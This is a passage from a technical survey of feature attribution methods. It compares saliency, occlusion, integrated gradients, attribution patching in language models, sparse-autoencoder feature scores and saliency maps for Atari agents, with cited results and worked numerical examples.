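| IG, black baseline | 7.93 | 5.71 | 11.89 | 6.44 | 5.83 | 4.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 5.03 | 9.24 | 5.77 | 5.17 | 4.43 |
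| LIME | 7.68 | 5.38 | 12.62 | 5.79 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 5.14 | 12.82 | 6.14 | 5.81 | 4.73 |

The perturbation methods here, LIME and KernelSHAP, cover and uncover about 80 irregular regions of the image and give every pixel in a region the same score.

On VGG-16, the gradient does better than LIME when the test removes individual pixels and worse when it removes squares, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. The most likely reason is that each method does well when the pattern of removal resembles the pattern of its scores. A gradient map scatters its highest scores, so the pixel test puts grey dots over much of the picture, which confuses the network. LIME's scores suit the removal of whole areas.

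IG is only slightly better than the plain gradient on ResNet-50 and is worse in one of the VGG-16 tests. SmoothGrad has the lowest values in every column, although it did worse than random under ROAR. Retraining, the treatment of signs and the choice of pixels or squares can therefore completely change how well a method appears to perform. Versions of LRP did better than all five methods on all three networks.

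In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare IG with plain occlusion, which the previous comparison leaves out, on networks that predict how many more cycles a jet engine can run. Their data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation, and each input holds 30 cycles of readings from several sensors. Occlusion replaced three consecutive readings from one sensor with zero, the sensor's average after rescaling. IG used 24 steps and a baseline of zeros.

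| Measure | IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Change after removing the top 20% of readings, simplest engine set | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles |
| The same, first set with six operating conditions | 41.5 cycles | 60.8 cycles |
| The same, second set with six operating conditions | 35.1 cycles | 51.6 cycles |
| Remaining difference after restoring only the top 20%, simplest set | 11.7 cycles | 10.7 cycles |
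| Correlation between maps before and after 5% noise | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation between maps from two training runs | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The two methods perform about equally well on the simplest set, and occlusion does better on the others. Its lead may be partly an artefact, because with six operating conditions, a sensor's overall average may never occur in any of them, so a zero could be a very unusual reading. The study has no random ranking to show how much such unusual readings contribute to the lead. It is also small, with 40 engines in the simplest set and 20 in each of the others.

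The last two rows show why stability needs more than one test. Adding noise to the readings hardly changed either map, but training a second network of the same kind changed both considerably. The two networks may rely on different features, as with the retrained loan model, so the methods may not be at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested attention weights, which indicate how strongly a transformer draws on each time step. Removing the top 20% of time steps changed the prediction by only 12.6 cycles. The weights came from a different network and could not distinguish between sensors, so this is weak evidence that attention is worse. Their advice to publish a deletion curve with every heatmap is still useful, especially if the curve for a random ranking is included.

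### When a method optimizes the test itself

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, turn the test into a training target. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the attributions, while the network under study stays fixed:

1. The second network gives every pixel of a training image a score.
2. The algorithm adds random noise to the scores and picks a random number k.
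3. It keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and fills the rest with black, a blurred copy or noise.
4. The fixed network classifies the result, and the second network adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the original class.

The average of that probability over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top k pixels is a yes-or-no step with no useful derivative, so the algorithm uses the derivative of a smooth approximation instead. Training took 12 to 16 minutes for each of four classifiers, and once trained, the method needs no gradients.

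The scores below are insertion area minus deletion area for 1,000 ImageNet images. RISE is an occlusion method that covers many random parts of an image and records how the model's output changes.

| Classifier | Gradient | IG | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.532 | 0.395 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.253 | 0.468 |
| ViT | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.336 | 0.506 |

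RISE does much better than IG on the two older convolutional networks, but takes about 140 times as long. IG does much better on the vision transformer. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth, rounded maps suit the older networks better than networks that divide an image into patches.

The ranking of IG and RISE on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, differs between two comparisons. IG is ahead in the table, which uses black for deletion and blur for insertion. RISE is ahead in a second comparison, which tests black, blur and noise separately, and it leads with all three, for example by 0.267 to 0.191 with black. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, which is true within the second comparison but not across both.

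Ra-NEM's high scores are harder to interpret than the other methods' scores because it was trained to do well on this kind of test. For a user who wants to know which pixels are enough to keep the label when the rest are black or blurred, optimizing the insertion area is the right approach, and the score measures how well the method does this. Møller and colleagues also report good results on other checks. Ra-NEM had to remove only 16.8% of the pixels to change ResNet50's label, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for IG. Its maps changed little under noise and a lot when the weights were randomized.

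The score is weaker evidence of what the network relied on in the intact picture. A method that searches for high scores can exploit flaws in the test. The second network could learn to cut out shapes that the classifier recognises against black, even if those shapes played no part in the original prediction. Rong and colleagues mention earlier work that found this kind of leak in methods where a trained network produces the explanations. Showing that the label changes when only a few pixels are blacked out does not rule out the problem, because that check has the same weakness.

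Optimizing insertion does not guarantee a good deletion score either. Møller and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent, but they define the deletion curve by removing the least important features first, which gives the insertion curve in reverse. The usual deletion test removes the most important features first, and the four-patch example shows that the two are then not equivalent. The best order for insertion in that example is 1, 3, 4, 2, but its deletion area is 0.750, much worse than the 0.475 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

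### Planting a feature the method should find

Another approach avoids the question of how to remove features. Researchers build a shortcut into the data, train a network that relies on it, and check whether the attribution method finds it:

1. Choose an artefact, such as a small tag in the corner of a picture.
2. Add it to the training images of one class.
3. Train a network, and confirm that adding the tag to other images changes its answers.
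4. Compute attributions for images with the tag, and measure how much of the total score falls on it.
5. Repeat with a network trained on data without the shortcut, to find out how often the method raises a false alarm.

The confirmation in step 3 is essential because a network may ignore a tag if the object is easy to recognise. A stricter design assigns the labels at random, so only the artefact predicts them. BlockMNIST, where the class depends on only one of two blocks, is similar, as are the planted-trigger tests in which logits did better than probabilities.

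The measurement in step 4 needs to be compared with chance. A 20 by 20 pixel tag covers 0.8% of a 224 by 224 image. If 8% of the total score falls on the tag, that is ten times the share expected by chance, but someone looking at the heatmap would still see 92% of the importance outside the tag.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing datasets so that the correct attributions were known. On these datasets, they found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (excerpts of text that a model selects to support its answer). They recommend testing any new attribution method this way before using it in practice.

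A less demanding version of this test checks only the relative importance of features. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built a dataset and trained models so that the same feature was known to matter more to one model than to another. An attribution method should score that feature higher for the first model. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to give high scores to features that mattered little.

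For text, a planted shortcut can be a word that always appears with one label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) argues that someone debugging a model looks mainly at the top of the ranking, so the test should be whether the planted word ranks first. It cites an earlier attempt on film reviews in which the planted word ranked first in only 12% to 13% of cases. It also finds that a method that detects single-word shortcuts may miss more complex ones, and that results depend on the task. For example, a shortcut might need two words together, and occlusion and path methods divide the credit for such interactions differently.

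### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

In all these tests, the researchers know where the shortcut is, but a user looking for an unexpected flaw does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the user's situation with models verified to rely on planted artefacts. They tested feature attribution, methods for finding human concepts inside a network, and methods that rank training examples by influence.

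None of the three kinds of explanation was effective when the user did not know what the artefact was. They did especially poorly on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. If it highlights the grass behind a dog, the network could be responding to the grass's colour, its texture or the blur.

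Attribution methods also pointed to shortcuts in models that did not use them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and an auditor using heatmaps flags 60% of those and 30% of the others. The auditor would flag 6 flawed models and 27 sound ones, so more than four in five warnings would be false.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to measure how well any kind of explanation detects shortcuts that are unknown in advance, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Both positions could be right if explanations contain traces of a shortcut that a statistical comparison can detect but a person cannot. Such traces would help a team that can train a clean model for comparison, but not someone who has only one model and its heatmaps.

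A suspicion that the model relies on a specific artefact, such as a watermark on an X-ray, is easier to check. Researchers can erase the artefact and run the model again to see whether its output changes, and they can also test the effect of adding the artefact to other images. A heatmap can suggest what to erase, but one that shows nothing unusual is poor evidence that the model has no shortcuts.

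## Gradient scores for the internal components of language models

Researchers can test an internal component of a language model by replacing its value with one that the model computes on another prompt. This largely avoids the unfamiliar inputs that complicate removal tests. It also measures the component's effect directly, so researchers can check how well a gradient score predicts that effect.

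Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of many neurons, process each token separately. Attribution methods can score these components the same way they score pixels or words.

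### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

Activation patching needs two matched prompts. For example, a model should complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A contrasting prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the model no reason to prefer Mary to John. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original prompt x and record a metric M, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
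2. Run it on the contrasting prompt x′ and save all the activations.
3. Run it on x again, but replace one component's activation a with its saved value a′, and let the later layers respond.
4. Record the change in M, and repeat the last two steps for every other component.

The effect of the component is

Δ = M(x with a replaced by a′) − M(x)

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster estimate. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient at the original prompt:

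Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

This is gradient times input with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. If the activation is a vector, the dot means multiplying element by element and adding the results.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the components together. Activation patching takes one forward pass for each component, plus two initial ones, so a model with 10,000 components needs 10,002 forward passes. The number can be far higher. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

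Even the exact effect of swapping a component is an incomplete measure of its importance. Kramár and colleagues point out that later components can compensate for the swap, which makes its effect look small. Occlusion has the same weakness when two features are redundant. The effect of a swap also depends on the contrasting prompt, as other attributions depend on the baseline.

### How closely the estimates match real patches

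*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect linear agreement.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
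| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |

The estimates are good for attention outputs in most of the smaller models but useless for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Linear estimates work better for small changes, and swapping a whole layer's output is a large one. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect better results for single neurons and heads than for whole layers.

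Correlations do not show how large the errors are. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. It was 15% to 22% on tasks like the one about Mary and John, and 42% to 69% on factual recall, where a random token replaced one of the words.

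The estimate can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation (0.089) between estimated and actual effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for changes to directions in the instructions, but the actual effect was negative.

Poor estimates of effect size may still be good enough to shortlist components. Kramár and colleagues rank components by attribution patching, then check the top of the list with real patches. In their tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important components with fewer passes than the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching random groups. Checking removes false positives, so the errors that matter most are important components that score too low to reach the shortlist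 (false negatives).

### False negatives from saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the rest, its weight is almost 1 and barely changes when the scores change slightly. A classifier's final softmax flattens in the same way, but the attention softmax is inside the model, so explaining a logit instead of a probability does not avoid the problem.

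Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens. The weight on the first is w = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the first token's score minus the second's, and the metric is M = 4w. On the original prompt, g is 8 and w is 0.9997. Swapping in the first token's key from the contrasting prompt lowers g to −2 and w to 0.1192.

| Method | Calculation | Change in M |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 4 × (0.1192 − 0.9997) | −3.52 |
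| Attribution patching | 4 × 0.000335 × (−10) | −0.013 |
| Attribution patching with recomputed attention | 4 × (0.1192 − 0.9997) | −3.52 |

Attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of about 260. The error also depends on the direction of the swap. When g is raised from −2 to 8, the estimate uses the slope of w at −2, which is 0.105, and comes to 4.20, only 19% more than the true effect of 3.52.

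The last row shows the first of two fixes in AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues. It recomputes the attention weights exactly with the swapped query or key, and uses the gradient only for what happens after that:

Δ̂ = (w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w

The estimate is exact here because M is linear in w. Applying the fix to all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes. In a test of Pythia-12B on naming the country a city is in, the fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

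### False negatives from cancelling effects

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that take it as input. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, that effect becomes −1.98 and the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

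The other fix, GradDrop, computes the estimate once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then combines the absolute values:

ĉ = [1/(L − 1)] · Σₗ |Δ̂ₗ|

Suppose a model has 12 layers and the component's whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. These estimates sum to 2.2, and dividing by 11 gives 0.2. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component's score is now ten times higher, so it is more likely to reach the shortlist.

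GradDrop adds a backward pass for each layer. It greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among Pythia-12B's neurons, though the evidence that cancellation caused these false negatives is mixed. Of the three neurons highlighted, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend both fixes for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend recomputed attention for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. To check for components that the shortlist may have missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and put a statistical upper limit on their effects.

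### Correcting the remaining error

For a swap of δ = a′ − a, the error of attribution patching is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the layers after the component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections that look only at the component itself therefore miss most of the problem.

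They propose computing the quadratic term with one more backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the estimate Δ̂ gives a reliability score, and values near 1 or above warn that the estimate may be unreliable. In the attention example, the score is 5, which correctly flags the estimate. But adding the term hardly helps, because the curve is so flat at g = 8 that the estimate only moves from −0.013 to −0.080. Splitting the swap into five equal steps and correcting each one gives −3.80, which is 8% too large.

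Results on real models were also uneven. For Llama-3.1-8B, one correction reduced the error on the name-identification task from 19.8% to 8.4%, and five steps reduced it to 3.5%. On factual recall, five steps reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. For Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error on the name task.

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for the correction, or ten with five steps. Patching the component takes only one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The analysis helps explain the errors, but real patches seem the better choice for a shortlist.

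Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, get more out of each real patch. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows for a single prompt:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample of components, spread evenly from low to high estimates, and find the median error.
3. Patch the components with the largest estimates too.
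4. Add the median error to the estimates for all the components that remain.

If the sampled errors are −0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, so every remaining estimate rises by 0.03 and the one extreme error has no influence. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this correction gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead gave worse results than no correction in eight of nine settings.

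Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can be used to correct average effects on others. This correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on the name task with Qwen2.5-7B.

### Integrated gradients and relevance rules

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the model that can do a task without the rest. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when every connection outside the circuit carries activations from the contrasting prompt. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between components, so testing each one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect.

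Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients (IG). Their EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradients. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ − z) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂v at blend k

where z and z′ are the outputs of u on the two prompts, the gradient is with respect to the input of v, and L is a loss, such as the negative of the metric. Five steps were enough, and they serve all the connections at once. The averaging also makes it possible to use losses that measure how far the output has moved from the original. Such a loss is at its minimum on the original prompt, so plain EAP gives every connection a score of zero.

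On each of six tasks with GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, and the correlation was always higher than for EAP. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of connections less accurately than EAP did. Its advantage was in the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a circuit. On matching verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG found the essential link from the token vectors to the first MLP. On the name task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patches passed 80%.

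RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, needs no extra passes. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which are computed by treating parts of the calculation as constants. For an activation function of the form z·Φ(z), it uses the ratio of output to input, Φ(z), instead of the derivative. For a product of two activations, it gives each factor half the credit. Gradient times input would give each factor full credit, which counts the product twice, as occlusion does for x₁x₂.

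RelP raised the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956, and for the residual stream in Gemma2-2B from 0.391 to 0.769. For Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, the correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62. RelP also requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares such methods by the circuits they find. One of its measures is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Across 11 combinations of model and task, EAP averages 0.93, while EAP-IG averages 1.56 and beats it in every one. A version of EAP-IG that blends each layer's activations instead of the token vectors averages 1.30 and takes longer. The choice of replacement activations matters about as much as the choice of gradient, since EAP averages only 0.47 when it uses average activations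 instead of those from a contrasting prompt.

A score above 1 means that a circuit outperforms the whole model, probably because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. The score therefore reflects how useful a circuit is more than how accurately the method estimates effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes how gradients pass through softmax and other steps to find better circuits. But when Zhang and Wang tested this method on the effects of single heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

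### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, or features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores for SAE features predict the effects of changing those features.

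One study took features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and trained two probes, small classifiers that use these features to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. It used SHAP, integrated gradients (IG) and the gradient times the feature's difference from a baseline to score each feature's contribution to the probes' outputs. To measure the features' real effects on GPT-2, it added a set amount to one feature at a time, at the last token, and recorded the change in the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects over 116 features.

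| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG and gradient (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the values 0.256, 0.278, 0.279 and 0.410 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The attribution methods weakly predict the size of an effect, and their agreement with its direction is not statistically significant. On the neural-network probe, the methods agreed much more with one another than with the effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right about the model.

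The design explains some of this failure. The scores describe the probe, while the interventions act on GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. The averaging is a problem too. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the baseline sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly due to chance, and so is the sign of the score. Adding an amount to a feature tests how sensitive the output is to that feature. For a linear probe, this sensitivity is the feature's weight, so it is unsurprising that the weight best predicts the direction of the effect.

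Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem and predicted direction better than the averages did, but among active features the correlations were still only 0.14 and 0.09 for the two probes. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and checked whether the scores ranked the features that had changed above others. The scores did so 79% of the time when the researchers added a positive or negative clause, but only 52% of the time when they removed an emotional word, where guessing would give 50%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays no part.

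### Training models to have faithful attributions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, argues that better methods for existing models will not solve the problem. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not teach a model how to respond to a missing word, make its gradients match the effects of large changes, or tie its computation to concepts that people recognise. The paper proposes training models so that attributions predict the effects of interventions.

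Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a model that learns to fill in masked tokens. A masked token is a familiar input for it, so masking a word and recording the change in a logit avoids the unfamiliar inputs that undermine other removal tests. Just before the output, the model also has a layer that splits each logit into contributions from named concepts and a remainder:

logit = Σ φ_c + ρ

If cooking contributes 2.0, travel 0.5 and the remainder 0.3, the logit is 2.8, and removing the cooking contribution leaves exactly 0.8.

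Even with this guarantee, masking one of two redundant words has no effect, however familiar the mask is. The sum is exact only for changes at the concept layer, and it does not explain how earlier layers produced the concepts. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a "sports" concept also carries hidden information about gender, so its score would be numerically correct but its description misleading.

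Most of the extra work is in the data. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. In training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computation, adding this layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone. The approach also requires training a new model, so it cannot make an existing model's gradients more reliable.

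## Computing importance scores for reinforcement-learning policies

A classifier has one logit per class, but an agent can output action logits, Q-values, advantages and a state value, so anyone explaining its behaviour has to choose which output to explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 32 works on saliency maps for agents among papers published up to 2024. Fifteen use attention mechanisms, ten perturb the input and seven use gradients. Most of the experiments use Atari video games, and the methods differ in which output they explain.

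### Which output to explain

| Output | Question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| State value, V(s) | What makes this situation good or bad? | Does not concern the choice of action |
| Q-value, Q(s, a) | What makes this situation good or bad if the agent does a? | The state value can swamp the effect of the action |
| Difference, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) | Why is a better than b? | May be so small that it is mostly noise |
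| Action probability | What changes how often the agent picks a? | Flat when the agent is confident |
| Logit gap between a and b | What favours a over b in a softmax policy? | Depends on a sensible choice of b |

An agent's Q-values can differ very little between actions compared with their overall size, a problem that classifiers don't have. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained an agent on the video game Seaquest. The Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15.

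An invented agent with two actions shows what this can do to a saliency map:

Q(s, left) = 15x₁ + 0.04x₂

Q(s, right) = 15x₁

Here x₁ is the oxygen level and x₂ is 1 if there is a fish on the right. The gradient of Q(s, left) is 15 for oxygen and 0.04 for the fish, so the map highlights the oxygen bar, which has no effect on the choice. The gradient of the difference between the Q-values is 0 for oxygen and 0.04 for the fish. Subtracting one Q-value from another always removes the state value, because each Q-value is the state value plus an advantage. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) advises users to decide whether they want to explain the state value or the advantage.

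Before explaining an agent's choice, it helps to check how much the actions' Q-values differ. Wang and colleagues point out that when Q-values are close, a little noise during training can reorder the actions. An explanation of why the agent went left may then reflect only that noise.

The action probabilities of a confident softmax policy are as flat as those of a confident classifier, and the logit gap again avoids this.

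### Gradients of the value and the advantage

Wang and colleagues applied gradient saliency to a dueling network, which splits after its convolutional layers into one stream for the state value and another for the advantages. The network combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

They computed two maps for each frame, |∂V/∂xᵢ| and |∂A(s, a\*)/∂xᵢ|, where a\* is the action with the highest advantage.

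In their example, the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was almost blank when the road ahead was clear and highlighted a car when one was directly ahead. This makes sense because steering matters only when there is something to avoid, but the published example covers just two moments of one game.

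The formula for Q leaves part of the raw advantage A arbitrary. Adding the same function of the screen to every action's raw advantage does not change any Q-value, because the formula subtracts the average advantage, which changes by the same amount. The gradient of a raw advantage can therefore contain an arbitrary component, like the gradient of a single logit. Subtracting the average before differentiating removes this component.

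A blank map is also informative only if all frames use the same brightness scale. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that rescaling each frame separately made the maps flash, while using one scale for the whole video made them change more smoothly. Rescaling each frame would make the advantage map look as bright on an empty road as behind another car.

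### Blurring one part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, considered gradient maps of agents generally poor and proposed a perturbation method. Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory of earlier frames. For each position on the screen, the method works as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy B of the current frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
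2. Make a mask M that is strongest at the chosen position and fades with distance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two pictures pixel by pixel: I′ = I · (1 − M) + B · M.
4. Run the network on I′, leaving the earlier frames as they were, and compare the outputs.

If a pixel of the ball has a brightness of 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy, a mask value of 0.5 gives it a new brightness of 0.6. The ball is still on the screen, but its position is less certain. A grey square would remove the ball completely but would also add edges and a colour that are not in the game.

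The actor's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits u_a, and the critic's score is half the squared change in the state value:

S_actor = ½ · Σ_a [u_a(I) − u_a(I′)]²

S_critic = ½ · [V(I) − V(I′)]²

Greydanus and colleagues blurred only every fifth position in each direction of the 80-by-80-pixel frames, which takes 256 forward passes per frame instead of 6,400, plus one for the intact frame. The actor and critic share a network, so the same passes give both maps. A video of 2,000 frames still takes 514,000 forward passes. Gradient maps for both outputs would take 2,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes.

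Separate maps for the actor and the critic can show how the two outputs differ. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was taking aim, and the critic's map highlighted it later, when a reward was close. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the critic's map began to highlight the far left of the wall shortly before the agent tunnelled through it.

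Blurring an evenly coloured area changes nothing, so such an area scores zero even if the agent relies on it being empty. The method can also miss information that the agent has stored in memory. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle but hardly the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. But the blur hides the ball in only one frame, and the network could still estimate the ball's position from earlier frames.

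They also tested the memory by shrinking its values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most when done just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, because any disturbance might have the largest effect at that moment.

### Is a blur better than a gradient?

Greydanus and colleagues argue that their method is a kind of gradient with a more meaningful direction. For a small change to the frame,

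u_a(I′) − u_a(I) ≈ Σᵢ (I′ᵢ − Iᵢ) · ∂u_a/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the slope of the logit in the direction of the blurred frame, multiplied by the distance moved. An unrestricted gradient can point towards pixel patterns that never occur in the game, whereas a blur always makes part of the screen less distinct. They hypothesize that this is why their maps are easier to interpret.

The formula can also be used to test the hypothesis. Computing its right-hand side requires only ordinary gradients, with one backward pass per action, and gives estimates for all 256 positions. If maps of these estimates were as clear as the blur maps, the direction of the change would explain the improvement. If not, the size of the change would matter too, for example because the logits are flat near the original frame.

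*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* argues against gradients based on how the maps look. Its only direct comparison of gradient and blur maps is a figure that uses one frame of Breakout, and Greydanus (2017) published the figure's code in a notebook of the same name. The brightness factors for the actor and critic are 1 and 15 in the gradient maps, and 200 and 100 in the blur maps.

The code also does not differentiate the logit of the chosen action. It weights each action's gradient by that action's own logit and adds the results:

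Σ_a u_a · ∂u_a/∂xᵢ = ∂/∂xᵢ [½ · Σ_a u_a²]

This is the gradient of half the sum of the squared logits. It changes if the network adds the same number to every logit, even though the policy stays the same. The figure therefore shows only that one unusual gradient map looked worse than one blur map, not that gradients of a logit gap would be worse or that the blur map is more faithful.

### A high score for an unchanged policy

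The blur score has a similar weakness. If a blur raises all four action logits by 2, the score is ½ · (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 8, but the action probabilities do not change. If another blur changes the logits from 2, 1, 0 and 0 to 1, 2, 0 and 0, the score is only ½ · (1 + 1) = 1, even though the probability of the first action falls from 0.61 to 0.22 and the second action becomes the most probable.

Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps looked sharper. Probabilities would avoid the false score of 8, but would hardly change for a confident agent. A better choice is the change in the gap between the chosen action a and its closest rival b:

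[u_a(I) − u_b(I)] − [u_a(I′) − u_b(I′)]

This score is 0 for the first blur and 2 for the second. It also keeps the sign, which shows whether the blurred detail favoured the action or counted against it, and it needs no extra runs of the network. Huber and colleagues found that maps from the original score depended little on the network's output layer, and that scoring only the chosen action made them depend on it much more.

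### SARFA: effects on one action

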